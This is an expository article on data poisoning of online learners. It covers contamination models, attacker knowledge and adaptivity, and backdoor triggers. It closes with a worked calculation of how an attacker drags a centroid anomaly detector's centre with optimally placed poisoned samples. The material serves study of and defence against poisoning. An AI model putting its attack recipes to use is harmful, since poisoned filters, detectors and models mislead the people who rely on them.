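# Data poisoning of online learning when an attacker controls a fixed share of the stream

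## Online learning and how poisoned samples enter it

In online learning, a machine learning model updates as data arrive, instead of learning once from a finished dataset. A spam filter that adjusts each time someone marks a message as junk works this way. In a data poisoning attack, an attacker supplies misleading samples so that the model learns the wrong thing. If the attacker supplies a fixed share of the stream, say one sample in a hundred, that proportion stays the same however long the model keeps learning. How far the attacker can shift the model depends heavily on the rule used to update it.

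### Learning from a stream

A stream is a sequence of samples x₁, x₂, x₃, … that reach the learner one at a time. A sample can be a single number, such as a sensor reading, or an input paired with its correct answer, such as the words of an email and the label "spam". The model's predictions depend on adjustable numbers called its parameters, θ. A loss function ℓ(θ, x) measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits the sample x.

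Offline learning has a training phase followed by a separate testing phase. An online learner alternates between the two: it predicts, receives the right answer, incurs a loss and updates its parameters before the next sample comes. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) starts with a guessing game of this kind. In each round, an opponent secretly picks a number between 0 and 1 and the player guesses it. The player's loss is the squared difference between the guess and the number.

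The standard update rule is online gradient descent, which Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, describe as "perhaps the most basic yet widely-used algorithm". The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which a change of parameters would raise the loss on the newest sample fastest. The learner takes a small step the opposite way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇ℓ(θₜ, xₜ)

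Here η is the step size, or learning rate, which sets how far the learner moves θ on each sample. The learner can then discard the sample because it only needs to keep θ.

The simplest case is a learner that estimates the mean of a stream of numbers. Its only parameter θ is its current estimate. Take half the squared difference, ½(θ − x)², as the loss. The gradient is then θ − x, and the rule becomes

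θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η (xₜ − θₜ)

so the estimate moves a fraction η of the way towards each new number. Suppose that the estimate starts at 0, the step size is ½, and the first three samples are 10, 12 and 8. The first gradient is 0 − 10 = −10, and the estimate rises by half of 10, to 5. The second gradient is 5 − 12 = −7, and the estimate rises by 3.5, to 8.5. The third sample lies below the estimate, so the gradient is positive, 8.5 − 8 = 0.5, and the estimate falls by 0.25, to 8.25.

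The same rule trains classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and answers +1 ("spam") or −1 ("not spam") according to the sign of the total. With the logistic loss, a common choice for this task, online gradient descent works out to

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η s y x, with s = 1 / (1 + exp(y θₜ·x))

where x is now the list of features, y is the label and θₜ·x is the weighted total. In words, the learner adds the features of each spam message to its weights and subtracts those of each legitimate one. The factor s lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 0 when the model already classifies the message correctly by a wide margin, and close to 1 when the model is badly wrong. Whoever writes a message therefore has a direct hand in the direction and the length of the step that follows it.

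### Constant and decreasing step sizes

The step size can change over time. If the learner of the mean uses η = 1/t on the t-th sample, its estimate is exactly the average of all samples so far. (Orabona uses the full squared difference as the loss and a step size of 1/(2t), which gives the same update.) The constant step size and the 1/t step size give the following estimates on the three samples above.

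| Step t | Sample | Estimate with η = ½ | Estimate with η = 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 11 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.25 | 10 |

The two step sizes differ in how much weight each sample keeps. With a step size of 1/t, each of the first t samples has weight 1/t after t steps. With a constant step size η, sample i has weight η(1 − η)ᵗ⁻ⁱ after t steps, so its weight is multiplied by 1 − η each time a new sample arrives. In the table, the final 8.25 is half of 8, plus a quarter of 12, plus an eighth of 10, plus an eighth of the starting value 0. With a more typical step size of 0.05, the newest 14 samples together carry just over half of the total weight.

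This fading of old samples lets a learner follow change. If the true mean is 10 for a thousand samples and then jumps to 20, the average of all samples is only about 10.9 a hundred samples after the jump, while a learner with a constant step size of 0.05 has reached about 19.9. However, an estimate that rests mostly on recent samples stays noisy, whereas the average of a stable stream converges to the true mean. The standard conditions for convergence are that the step sizes add up to infinity, so that the learner can recover from any starting point, and that their squares add up to a finite number, so that random fluctuations die out. A step size of 1/t meets both conditions, but a constant one fails the second.

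Designers often accept noise so that a model can adapt to changing data, but the update rule responds the same way to real changes and to changes an attacker has manufactured. *Online AutoML* (2026), a paper on networks of internet-connected devices, warns that an attacker can gradually feed harmful samples into a stream, so that the model learns wrong patterns before anyone notices.

### Data poisoning

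The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. A clean sample comes from the distribution the learner is meant to learn, while a poisoned sample is chosen by the attacker to mislead it. Poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker leaves the model unchanged and disguises an input so that the trained model misjudges it. For example, a spammer who misspells a word to get one message past a filter is using evasion, while one who sends messages so that the filter will misjudge other mail is using poisoning. With an online learner, a single message can do both, because the filter first classifies it and may then learn from it. The message counts as poisoning if the update it causes harms later predictions.

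Some attackers control only part of a sample. In label flipping, one of the simplest attacks, the attacker attaches wrong labels to training examples. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker chooses the example but not its label. NIST cites malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a platform that collects threats, and antivirus signatures or other outside methods then label it.

The systems most open to such attacks are those whose training data come from people with a motive to corrupt them:

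- Spam filters learn from mail that spammers themselves write.
- Attack detectors in industrial plants often retrain on data from normal operation, to keep up with slow drift in the plant's signals, and an intruder who imitates a corrupted sensor during retraining can lead the detector to overlook a real attack later.
- Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding assistant, collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions in each training cycle and can produce a new version of its model every five hours. These are large batches rather than single samples, but the users still supply the stream.

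### What the attacker wants

Researchers distinguish attacks by their aim. In availability poisoning, also called untargeted poisoning, the attacker tries to raise error on all inputs until the model is useless. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) describes such an attack on the spam filter SpamBayes. The attacker fills spam with words from ordinary correspondence, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and begins to reject legitimate mail.

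Targeted poisoning causes errors on inputs the attacker chooses and leaves the model's other behaviour intact. Goldblum and colleagues cite an attack that changed how a speech recogniser classified a particular person's utterance of a particular digit.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger. The attacker adds a pattern, such as a small mark in the corner of an image, to the poisoned samples and pairs it with the desired output. The trained model behaves normally unless an input contains the mark. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the BadNets attack showed a small number of such samples is enough to plant a backdoor. The attacker needs access to the training data to plant the backdoor and to the finished model's inputs to present the trigger.

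An operator who tracks a model's accuracy will usually notice availability poisoning, because accuracy falls, but can miss a targeted attack or a backdoor. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) therefore favours measuring a backdoor by its attack success rate, meaning how often the trigger works, rather than by accuracy on clean test data alone.

When a learner estimates a single mean, an attacker can only push the estimate up or down. When the model has many parameters, the attacker can make it wrong on some inputs while it stays right on others. Wang and colleagues cover the whole range of attacks by defining the attacker's target as a complete set of parameters that the learner should end up with. The target may be a model that errs everywhere or only where it suits the attacker.

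*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) distinguishes a semi-online attacker, who cares only about the model at the end of the stream, from a fully online one, who wants to do damage throughout. The semi-online case fits a classifier trained on a stream and then deployed. The fully online case fits a stock-price predictor that never stops learning, since every bad prediction along the way costs its owner money. In both cases, the position of a poisoned sample matters because a change at one point in the stream alters every later state of the model.

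### One enormous sample

A plain running average has no protection at all. Suppose that 999 clean samples have an average of 10, and that the attacker replaces the thousandth, which would also have been 10, with 1,000,010. The average jumps to 1,010. The displacement, meaning the distance by which the attack moves the learner from where clean data would have taken it, is 1,000. Nor is there anything special about that figure. To bring the estimate from θ to any target m at step t, the attacker sends the number

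x = θ + t (m − θ)

and the next estimate is exactly m. A longer history only obliges the attacker to send a larger number.

With a constant step size of η = 0.05, the same sample moves the estimate by 50,000, because the newest sample now has a weight of one twentieth instead of one thousandth. But the constant-step learner recovers in fewer samples. It loses 5% of its displacement with each clean sample and is within 1 of its proper value after 211 of them, while the running average needs another 999,000 to get equally close. Wang and Chaudhuri found a related effect in experiments on classifiers with four datasets, where learners whose step sizes shrank rapidly were more susceptible to attack. This is likely because the small later steps are slow to correct damage from the large early ones.

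Classifiers that learn by online gradient descent have the same flaw. In the logistic update, a sample that the model gets badly wrong moves the weights by almost η times the length of x, and nothing in the formula limits that length. The attacker's problem is trivial without some such limit, so Wang and Chaudhuri assume that the learner first pulls every input back into a bounded region, with each feature between −1 and 1.

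If sample values are bounded, the attacker has to keep inserting poisoned samples. In Orabona's guessing game, all numbers lie between 0 and 1, so the t-th sample can move the running average by at most 1/t. Orabona proves that a player who guesses the running average has regret below 4 + 4 ln T over T rounds, even against an opponent who chooses each number after seeing the guess. Regret is the player's total loss minus that of the best fixed guess chosen in hindsight. For 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 41 in total, or 0.004 a round.

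A learner can still have low regret when poisoning succeeds. If every clean sample is 0.2 and an attacker who supplies one sample in ten always sends 1, the running average tends to 0.28. In hindsight, 0.28 is also the best fixed guess for the full stream, including the poisoned samples, so the regret stays small even though the estimate remains wrong by 0.08 for as long as the attack continues.

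## What it means to control a fixed share of the samples

Controlling 10% of a stream can mean several things. Each sample may have a 10% chance of coming from the attacker. The attacker may be free to pick any 100 samples out of 1,000 and rewrite them. Or 100 poisoned samples may be added to 1,000 clean ones. Researchers in statistics, learning theory and computer security have studied all three versions, usually under different names. A learner that withstands one version can fail under another, because they differ in how the poison enters the stream and in what the attacker knows when choosing it.

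### Poison that arrives at random

The statistician Peter Huber proposed the simplest model in 1964. Clean samples follow a distribution P, the attacker picks another distribution Q, and the learner receives independent samples from the mixture

(1 − ε) P + ε Q

Under Huber contamination, each sample comes from the attacker's distribution Q with probability ε and from the clean distribution P otherwise, regardless of what came before. The number of poisoned samples is therefore random. If ε is 1%, a stream of 1,000 samples contains 10 poisoned ones on average, and usually between 4 and 16. Their positions are also random, so the attacker cannot time them to arrive in a burst.

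In Leslie Valiant's 1985 model of malicious errors, the poisoned positions are still random, but the attacker can adapt the poison as the stream proceeds. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Gregory Valiant, 2024, revised 2026) describes the model as a sequence of biased coin flips, one per sample. On tails, the learner gets a clean sample. On heads, the attacker chooses the sample, knowing all the earlier ones but none of the later ones. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2017) adds that the malicious attacker also knows the learner's full internal state, including its random choices.

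Work on online learners uses models close to Valiant's. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) let the attacker choose one poisoned sample at each step, after seeing everything the learner has done. The learner receives that sample with probability ε and a clean one otherwise. The model is meant for a service that learns from the feedback of many users, a small fraction of whom are hostile. The poisoned sample must lie in a permitted set, which represents limits such as input scaling or an outlier check.

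*Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping* (Merad and Gaïffas, 2023) applies the same coin flip to the gradient. With a probability below one half, the learner receives a gradient from an arbitrary distribution that may depend on its current parameters. This attacker is slightly stronger than one that sends samples, because it can supply a gradient that no real sample would produce.

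### Replacing samples of the attacker's choice

In the models above, the attacker cannot choose which clean samples the learner loses. A stronger attacker sees the whole sample and chooses which fraction ε of it to replace. Statisticians call this strong contamination, while learning theorists call it nasty noise, following a 2002 paper by Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz. Some papers cap the number of replacements at εn for n samples, and others draw the number at random with an average of εn.

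The power to choose which samples to replace matters most when the useful information is rare. Suppose 50 emails out of 1,000 show a new kind of spam. Under nasty noise, an attacker with a 5% share can replace all 50, so the filter never sees the new kind. Under malicious errors with the same share, the emails the attacker replaces are chosen at random, and on average only two or three of the 50 are among them.

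In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) study how large the difference between the two kinds of noise can become for algorithms with realistic running times. The difference almost disappears if the learner must work for every input distribution. In that setting, they convert any efficient learner that tolerates malicious noise into one that tolerates nasty noise at the same rate, with a somewhat larger error. This works because removing clean samples has the same effect as changing the input distribution, and the original learner already works for all distributions.

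If the learner only has to work for one known distribution, the gap can be arbitrarily large. For any factor r, the same paper constructs a task that an efficient algorithm can learn under malicious errors at some rate ε, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at the rate ε/r. The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert.

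In their task, the learner has to recover a hidden string of bits that appear as labels on many inputs. A malicious attacker who wants to hide a bit can send the same input with the opposite label. The contradiction shows that the bit is unreliable, so the learner can treat it as missing. A nasty attacker replaces the clean example, so the flipped bit looks genuine. The string contains few 1s, so a small budget is enough to turn them all into 0s. The learner then receives only zeros, whatever the original string was.

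The construction is artificial, and the paper also identifies a broad class of algorithms for which the gap is small. These algorithms ignore contradictory examples, so adding the same input once with each label does not change their output. Against them, a malicious attacker can imitate a replacement with two poisoned samples, one that cancels the clean example and one that takes its place. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious errors at rate ε, it therefore yields a learner that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below about ε/2. The difference between the two kinds of attack also depends on limited computing time, since with unlimited time an exhaustive search over all candidate models copes with both about equally well.

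Which model fits a stream depends on the attacker's access to it. An attacker who submits emails or product ratings can add samples but cannot stop other people's from arriving, whereas one who controls a network link or a sensor can suppress them. Merad and Gaïffas acknowledge that their model covers invalid entries in the stream but not the targeted removal of valid ones.

### Poison with correct labels

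Mahloujifar and colleagues study p-tampering, in which the attacker controls each sample independently with probability p, which plays the role of ε. The attacker knows the stream so far and the clean sample it is about to replace, but it may only substitute a sample that the clean distribution could have produced, with its correct label. It might send the same example repeatedly, which leaves the learner with less real information. The researchers call such attacks "defensible" because the attacker can always claim that its samples came from the ordinary source.

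An attacker who can put arbitrary poison in about half of the samples can add enough wrong labels to make the labels in a two-class problem independent of the inputs. Under p-tampering, however, the attacker must use correct labels. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that learning then remains possible for any constant p below 1, provided that some model in the learner's class fits the clean data perfectly.

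This result depends on the positions being chosen at random. The paper also considers attackers who choose the positions themselves, again with correct labels and at most pn replacements among n samples. Learning is still possible if the attacker must decide whether to replace each sample before seeing it. But if the attacker can see the sample first, there are problems that no learner can solve, because the attacker can wait for the samples that would distinguish two candidate answers and replace them with correct but uninformative ones.

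### Counted budgets and chosen positions

Security papers often limit the attacker to a number of samples, K, instead of specifying a probability. The attacker in Wang and Chaudhuri's 2018 paper modifies at most K samples anywhere in a stream of length T, so the share is at most K/T. The strongest attacker in the 2019 paper by Wang and colleagues inserts up to K samples at any position, which lengthens the stream, so the share is at most K/(T + K). A fixed K is a smaller share of a longer stream. For example, 100 modified samples are a tenth of a stream of 1,000 and a ten-thousandth of a stream of a million.

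Suppose that an attacker adds poison equal to 10% of the clean samples, for instance 100 poisoned samples to 1,000 clean ones. The learner receives 1,100 samples, and the share is 100/1,100 = 1/11, or about 9.1%. In general, adding r poisoned samples per clean one gives

ε = r / (1 + r), or equivalently r = ε / (1 − ε)

To control 10% of all samples, the attacker must add about 111 samples to 1,000 clean ones. The difference between measuring poison as a share of all samples and measuring it relative to the clean samples is negligible at 1% but large at high rates. For example, adding half as many poisoned samples as clean ones gives the attacker a share of one third. Papers use both conventions. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) fixes the share ε and lets the attacker add ε/(1 − ε) times the size of the clean sample. *On the Learnability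 of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) measures the attacker's budget relative to the clean sample, so its 10% is a share of 1/11.

The freedom to choose positions can matter much more than such conversions. Suppose a learner estimates the mean with a constant step size of 0.05, and an attacker may modify 100 of 1,000 samples. If the poisoned samples arrive at random, they carry about 10% of the weight in the learner's estimate at any time. If the attacker instead poisons the last 100 samples, they carry 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, of the weight in the final estimate. A running average weights every sample equally, so the same burst would carry exactly 10%. A 10% limit on the whole stream therefore does little to restrict the attacker's influence on a learner with a constant step size unless the limit also holds over short stretches of the stream.

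Wang and colleagues also consider a weaker attacker, who can add poison only at positions fixed in advance. This setting fits a learner that takes data from a compromised source at set times. The spacing of the positions determines how concentrated the poison can be. If every tenth sample comes from the compromised source, no stretch of 100 samples holds more than 10 poisoned ones.

The table compares the models.

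| Model | Poisoned samples | Who picks the positions | What the attacker sees before choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | Random number, εn of n on average | Chance | No samples |
| Malicious errors | Random number, εn of n on average | Chance | All earlier samples |
| Strong contamination, or nasty noise | Up to εn of n, replacing clean samples | The attacker | The whole sample |
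| p-tampering | Random number, pn of n on average, correct labels only | Chance | The earlier stream and the clean sample at that position |
| K insertions | Up to K, on top of the clean samples | The attacker | The whole clean stream |
| Preset positions | One for each preset position | Fixed in advance | The stream so far |

### What the attacker knows

An oblivious attacker, such as Huber's, must fix the distribution of the poison before seeing any data or any state of the learner. Lechner and colleagues assume an oblivious attacker that still knows the learner's algorithm and the exact distribution of the clean samples. It lacks only the particular samples that the learner will receive.

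An adaptive attacker sees the learner's current state before choosing the next poisoned sample. Merad and Gaïffas consider such an attacker, as do Bose and colleagues, who call it dynamic and contrast it with a static attacker that corrupts a dataset once, before training begins.

A clairvoyant attacker also knows the future clean samples. This is a strong assumption for a live system, but it fits the replay of a recorded stream and is useful for finding the worst case.

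These kinds of knowledge overlap. If the learner makes no random choices, an attacker who knows the update rule, the starting parameters and every past sample can calculate the current state without observing it, and a clairvoyant attacker can also calculate all future states. The clairvoyant attacker can therefore plan the whole attack in advance and gains nothing by reacting. Observing the state helps an attacker who cannot see the other samples or who faces a learner that makes random choices.

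The terms "semi-online" and "fully-online" combine what an attacker knows with what it aims to do, and their meaning has shifted. In Wang and Chaudhuri's 2018 paper, they differ only in aim. The semi-online attacker targets the final model, while the fully-online attacker targets the whole run. Both are clairvoyant, meaning they know the entire stream and its order, and can modify any K samples.

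In the 2019 paper, the semi-online attacker is still clairvoyant and still targets the final model, but it inserts samples instead of modifying them. The fully-online attacker now knows only the stream up to the current step, can act only at preset positions, and tries to maximise the learner's total loss on the clean samples. So a result about a "fully-online" attacker in one paper does not carry over to the other.

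Knowledge of the learner's design is a separate assumption. A white-box attacker knows the type of model, the training algorithm, settings such as the step size, and any defence. Both papers by Wang and Chaudhuri assume a white-box attacker, on the principle that a system should not depend on keeping its design secret. Bose and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes infer a model's hidden parameters from its predictions alone.

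An attacker with limited knowledge typically builds substitute models and hopes that poison designed for them also works on the real one. Goldblum and colleagues report mixed results from offline learning. One family of attacks alters training images so that a neural network represents them almost identically to a chosen target image. These attacks were unreliable when the attacker did not know the victim's network design and training settings. Another method, MetaPoison, in which the poison is crafted using a collection of different networks, succeeded against a commercial training service run by Google. A white-box analysis may thus overstate the danger from a particular attacker, but hiding the design is not a dependable defence.

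### When seeing the samples gives no advantage

Whether an attack succeeds can depend on whether the attacker sees the samples. Blanc, Lange and colleagues describe an algorithm that takes a long list of fair coin flips, coded as 0s and 1s, and outputs "yes" if the number of 1s is divisible by 100. An oblivious attacker can barely change the 1% chance of a "yes", but an attacker who sees the list can count the 1s and add enough to reach a multiple of 100.

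Blanc and Valiant prove that a learner can remove this advantage by discarding data at random. Their attackers are "sample-adaptive": they see the complete sample before corrupting it. In the terms used above, they are clairvoyant about the data. The theorem compares two situations:

- An algorithm A receives n samples that an oblivious attacker has corrupted.
- A larger sample of size m is drawn, a sample-adaptive attacker corrupts it, and A runs on n samples picked from it uniformly at random.

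Take any yes-or-no test of A's output, such as whether its error exceeds 5%. The highest probability of a "yes" that an attacker can achieve differs between the two situations by at most δ, provided that m is of the order of

n⁴ (ln d)² / δ⁴

Here d is the number of options the attacker has for a given sample, including leaving it alone. If the attacker can only delete samples, d = 2. If the attacker can replace a sample with anything, d is the number of possible samples, so ln d grows in proportion to the number of bits that describe a sample.

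The theorem covers many types of corruption because Blanc and Valiant describe each type by a cost function. Changing a sample x into y has cost ρ(x, y), and the average cost over all the samples may not exceed 1. If every change has cost 1/ε, the attacker can change up to a fraction ε of the samples, which is nasty noise. If changes to the label have cost 1/ε and changes to the input have infinite cost, the attacker can only change labels. The oblivious attacker has the same limit on average cost, but must change the distribution before anyone draws a sample.

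One direction of the proof is easy, since an attacker that sees the sample can imitate an oblivious attacker, which does not. The obvious proof of the other direction fails, as the paper's coin-flip example shows. Let the clean samples be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the attacker change up to half of them. It can always change the less common value to match the other, so the corrupted sample is all 0s or all 1s, and any two samples picked from it agree. An oblivious attacker cannot produce that pattern while keeping 0s and 1s equally likely overall, because its samples are independent.

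A random choice between an oblivious attacker that always sends 0s and one that always sends 1s does produce it. The main step of the proof generalizes this by showing that, after random subsampling, every sample-adaptive attack looks almost like a random choice among oblivious ones. At least one of these oblivious attacks must do as well as their average, so the sample-adaptive attacker cannot do much better than the best oblivious one.

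Following the bound in practice would take a very large number of samples. For n = 100, δ = 0.1 and an attacker who can only delete samples, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹¹ samples, before multiplying by an unspecified constant factor. The bound is useful because it shows that a finite and only polynomially larger sample is enough.

Blanc, Lange and colleagues had already proved the equivalence in the special case of attackers who only add samples. They also showed that algorithms that use data only through estimated averages need no subsampling, because an attacker who sees the sample can shift those averages hardly any further than an oblivious attacker can.

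### Tasks where seeing the samples still costs data

The equivalence allows the learner a larger sample, and some increase is unavoidable. Canonne, Hopkins, Li, Liu and Narayanan showed this in 2023 for Gaussian mean testing, where an algorithm must decide whether the mean of bell-shaped data in many dimensions is zero or clearly different from zero. Blanc and Valiant restate the result for attackers who add samples. With suitable parameters, n samples are enough against an oblivious attacker, but the learner needs about n^(4/3) against a sample-adaptive one, up to logarithmic factors. For n = 1,000, that would be roughly 10,000 samples.

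Blanc and Valiant add a case with a wider gap, for attackers who delete samples. The learner receives values drawn uniformly from an unknown subset of N possible values and has to estimate the subset's size. Against an oblivious attacker, roughly √N samples are enough. The learner can count repeated values, since repeats are more common when the subset is small. An attacker who sees the sample can delete the repeats, and the learner then needs roughly N samples.

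Lechner and colleagues later found a task that a learner can do when an oblivious attacker adds samples, but that no amount of data makes possible when the attacker sees the clean samples first. The learner has to estimate a distribution from a known class, which the researchers constructed, with error at most a constant multiple of the attacker's budget plus an arbitrarily small amount. The attacker who sees the clean samples adds the points that a deleting attacker would have removed from a sample of a different distribution, so samples from clearly different distributions look alike.

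This result is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's, and their paper now cites it. When the attacker can add anything, the sample size in Blanc and Valiant's result grows with the logarithm of the number of possible samples. Lechner and colleagues use a domain with infinitely many possible samples, and they describe their problem as "somewhat contrived". On a computer every sample has a finite number of bits, so in practice the gap would mean that the learner needs a large number of samples.

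### A learner whose state the attacker can watch

In all of these results, the attacker finishes before the algorithm starts. An adaptive attacker on an online learner can react to every update. Blanc, Lange and colleagues note that research on online problems uses "a notably different notion of adaptivity", in which the attacker responds to the algorithm's past behaviour. Whether Blanc and Valiant's theorem still applies depends on which features of the online setting are present.

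Receiving samples one at a time does not by itself harm the learner. Blanc and Valiant extend their result to Valiant's malicious errors, in which the attacker chooses each poisoned sample knowing only the earlier ones. The learner also does not have to store all m samples, because it can secretly pick n positions in advance and skip the rest.

Applying the theorem to a one-pass learner takes more work, because the theorem's subsample comes in random order, while the learner processes samples as they arrive. With a constant step size, the latest samples count most, and an attacker could send one kind of poison early and another kind late. The learner could store the n samples it keeps and shuffle them before learning. But it would then no longer be an online learner in any useful sense, because it would need memory for n samples and could not update until the stream had ended.

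The premise that the poison does not depend on the random subsample fails outright. The parameters move when the learner keeps a sample and stay the same when it skips one, so an attacker who watches them can tell which samples were kept and use that to choose later poison.

The divisible-by-100 rule shows how much an attacker can gain from seeing the learner's count. Suppose that clean samples are fair coin flips, that the attacker's share ε is 10%, and that the learner counts the 1s among the many samples it secretly keeps. If the attacker cannot see the count, the final number of 1s is divisible by 100 about 1% of the time, as with an oblivious attacker. If the attacker can see both the count and the number of samples kept so far, it can pick a multiple of 100 close to the expected total, then send a 1 whenever the count is behind the pace needed to reach it and a 0 whenever the count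 is ahead. Each kept sample then moves the count in the desired direction with probability 0.55, which is 0.1 from the attacker plus half of the remaining 0.9. The count ends exactly on the chosen multiple with probability about 2ε/(1 + ε), or 18%.

A learner can recover part of the guarantee by hiding its parameters while each batch arrives, updating on a random subsample in shuffled order, and only then revealing the result. If the share also holds within each batch, the argument of Blanc and Valiant should apply to every batch separately, with the errors δ adding up. Seeing the samples in a batch would then give the attacker little advantage. The attacker could still choose a new poison distribution for each batch based on the latest parameters, which random subsampling does not prevent. Protection against this has to come from the update rule. Bose and colleagues therefore analyse the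 rule and the attacker together, as a repeated game of chance in which the current parameters determine the attacker's best next sample.

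## A fully worked case: a running average under attack

A running average is much harder to poison if the learner ignores samples that lie too far from it. Centroid anomaly detection works this way. It keeps an average of past data, called the centre or centroid, and treats any sample more than a fixed distance r from it as an anomaly. Security engineers use the method to monitor network traffic because it is fast and can flag attacks that nobody has catalogued. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker can drag the centre, first with full control of the data and then with control of only a fixed share.

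### The best poisoned sample

The detector starts with a centre c computed from clean data. When a sample x arrives, the detector measures its distance from c. If the distance is more than r, the detector raises an alarm and discards the sample. Otherwise it accepts the sample and moves the centre a little towards it:

c ← c + (x − c) / n

This is the constant-step rule with η = 1/n, where n acts as the length of the detector's memory, or window. The radius r never changes. Operators usually set it by hand after looking at the alarms, and Kloft and Laskov warn that an attacker could poison a radius that adjusted automatically.

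The attacker wants to move the centre until the detector accepts a target, such as a malicious web request, that initially lies outside the radius. The attacker can add samples but cannot alter existing ones. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker always knows where the centre is, since anyone who eavesdrops on the same traffic can compute nearly the same average.

One enormous sample no longer works, because the detector discards it. The best poisoned sample lies exactly at distance r from the current centre, in the direction of the target. If a is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the original centre to the target, an accepted sample x moves the centre in that direction by

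(x − c)·a / n

The product (x − c)·a is the distance from c to x multiplied by the cosine of the angle between x − c and a. The distance is at most r and the cosine is at most 1, so no accepted sample can move the centre more than r/n along a. Only the sample c + r a reaches both limits. The largest gain is the same wherever the centre is, so an attacker who always sends this sample also makes the fastest progress overall.

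Suppose the data are single numbers, the centre is 0, r is 10, n is 100 and the target is 12. The attacker sends 10, and the centre moves to 0.1. The detector now accepts anything up to 10.1, so the attacker sends 10.1, and the centre moves to 0.2. After 20 such samples, the centre is at 2 and the detector accepts the target.

Kloft and Laskov measure the displacement D in the attack direction in units of r. In the example, D is 0.2 at the end.

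### An attacker who controls all the data

Suppose first that every new sample comes from the attacker. If the detector averages all the data it has ever seen, starting with n clean samples, the k-th poisoned sample has a weight of 1/(n + k) when it arrives. Each one adds that fraction of a radius, so after i poisoned samples

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Nelson and Joseph first proved a logarithmic bound of this kind in 2006. Solving the bound for i shows that the attacker needs at least n(eᴰ − 1) samples, a number that grows exponentially with the distance D. But the detector also adapts more and more slowly to real changes.

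With a fixed window, every poisoned sample has the same weight, 1/n, and adds the same amount:

D = i/n

This displacement has no upper limit. The table compares the number of poisoned samples needed in the two cases when n is 1,000.

| Displacement in radii | Average of all data | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 198 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,719 | 1,000 |
| 5 | about 147,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | about 22 million | 10,000 |

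The difference is very large at ten radii but negligible at a fifth of a radius, so unlimited memory gives little protection against a target just outside the boundary.

The update rule above removes a copy of the current centre from the average whenever a new sample arrives. A detector that stores its last n samples can instead remove the oldest one or a random one. Neither choice stops the attacker from moving the centre steadily, and with random removal the average displacement is again i/n.

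Removing the stored sample nearest to the new one did not stop the attack in Kloft and Laskov's tests, even though a new poisoned sample then tends to push out an earlier one. They used 100 stored samples and 500 poisoned ones, on artificial data with 2 to 100 dimensions, and the displacement still grew linearly. The attack was slow in two dimensions, but in 100 dimensions it was faster than against the simple rule. In high dimensions even the nearest stored sample is usually far away, so each replacement moves the average a long way.

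### Push and pull when the attacker has a fixed share

Suppose that the attacker controls a fixed share ε of the stream, as in Valiant's malicious error model, and sees the current centre before choosing each poisoned sample. Clean samples have their mean at the original centre and always lie within one radius of it. For the moment, suppose also that the detector accepts every clean sample, however far the centre has moved.

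The limit follows from the average effect of one new sample. All distances are in radii, and the centre has already moved by D.

1. With probability ε, the sample is poisoned. It lies one radius beyond the centre and pushes it forward by 1/n.
2. With probability 1 − ε, the sample is clean. Its average position is the original centre, a distance D behind, so on average it pulls the centre back by D/n.
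3. The average change is therefore (ε − (1 − ε)D) / n.

At the start D is 0, so there is no pull and the centre advances by ε/n per sample. The push stays the same as the centre moves, while the pull grows in proportion to D. They balance when ε = (1 − ε)D, which gives

D = ε / (1 − ε)

With a share of 5%, the limit is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053 radii. The attacker needs half of all samples to move the centre by a whole radius. In general, a displacement of D radii requires a share of D/(1 + D).

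The limit is larger than ε because the acceptance zone moves with the centre. If the zone were fixed, the attacker's samples could lie at most one radius from the original centre, and the average would settle at ε. Because it moves, the samples end up at a distance of 1 + D, and the balance becomes D = ε(1 + D). The difference is small when ε is 5%, but at 50% the final displacement is twice what it would be with a fixed zone.

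The same calculation shows how long the attack takes. The average distance still to go shrinks by a factor of 1 − (1 − ε)/n with each sample, so after i samples

average D = ε/(1 − ε) × [1 − (1 − (1 − ε)/n)ⁱ]

The table gives the limit for several shares and the total number of samples, clean and poisoned, needed to get 95% of the way to it when n is 1,000.

| Share ε | Limit in radii | Samples to reach 95% of the limit |
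|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 3,000 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 3,200 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 3,700 |
| 50% | 1 | 6,000 |
| 90% | 9 | 30,000 |

A window ten times as long makes the attack ten times slower, but the centre ends up in the same place because the limit does not depend on the window length n.

Kloft and Laskov checked the formula in a simulation with an attacker share of 5% and a window of 100,000. They spread the clean samples evenly over a circle in the plane and ran the attack ten times, for 500,000 samples each. The average displacement followed the predicted curve closely. The formula predicts that the centre will have moved 0.052 radii by the end of a run, just short of the limit.

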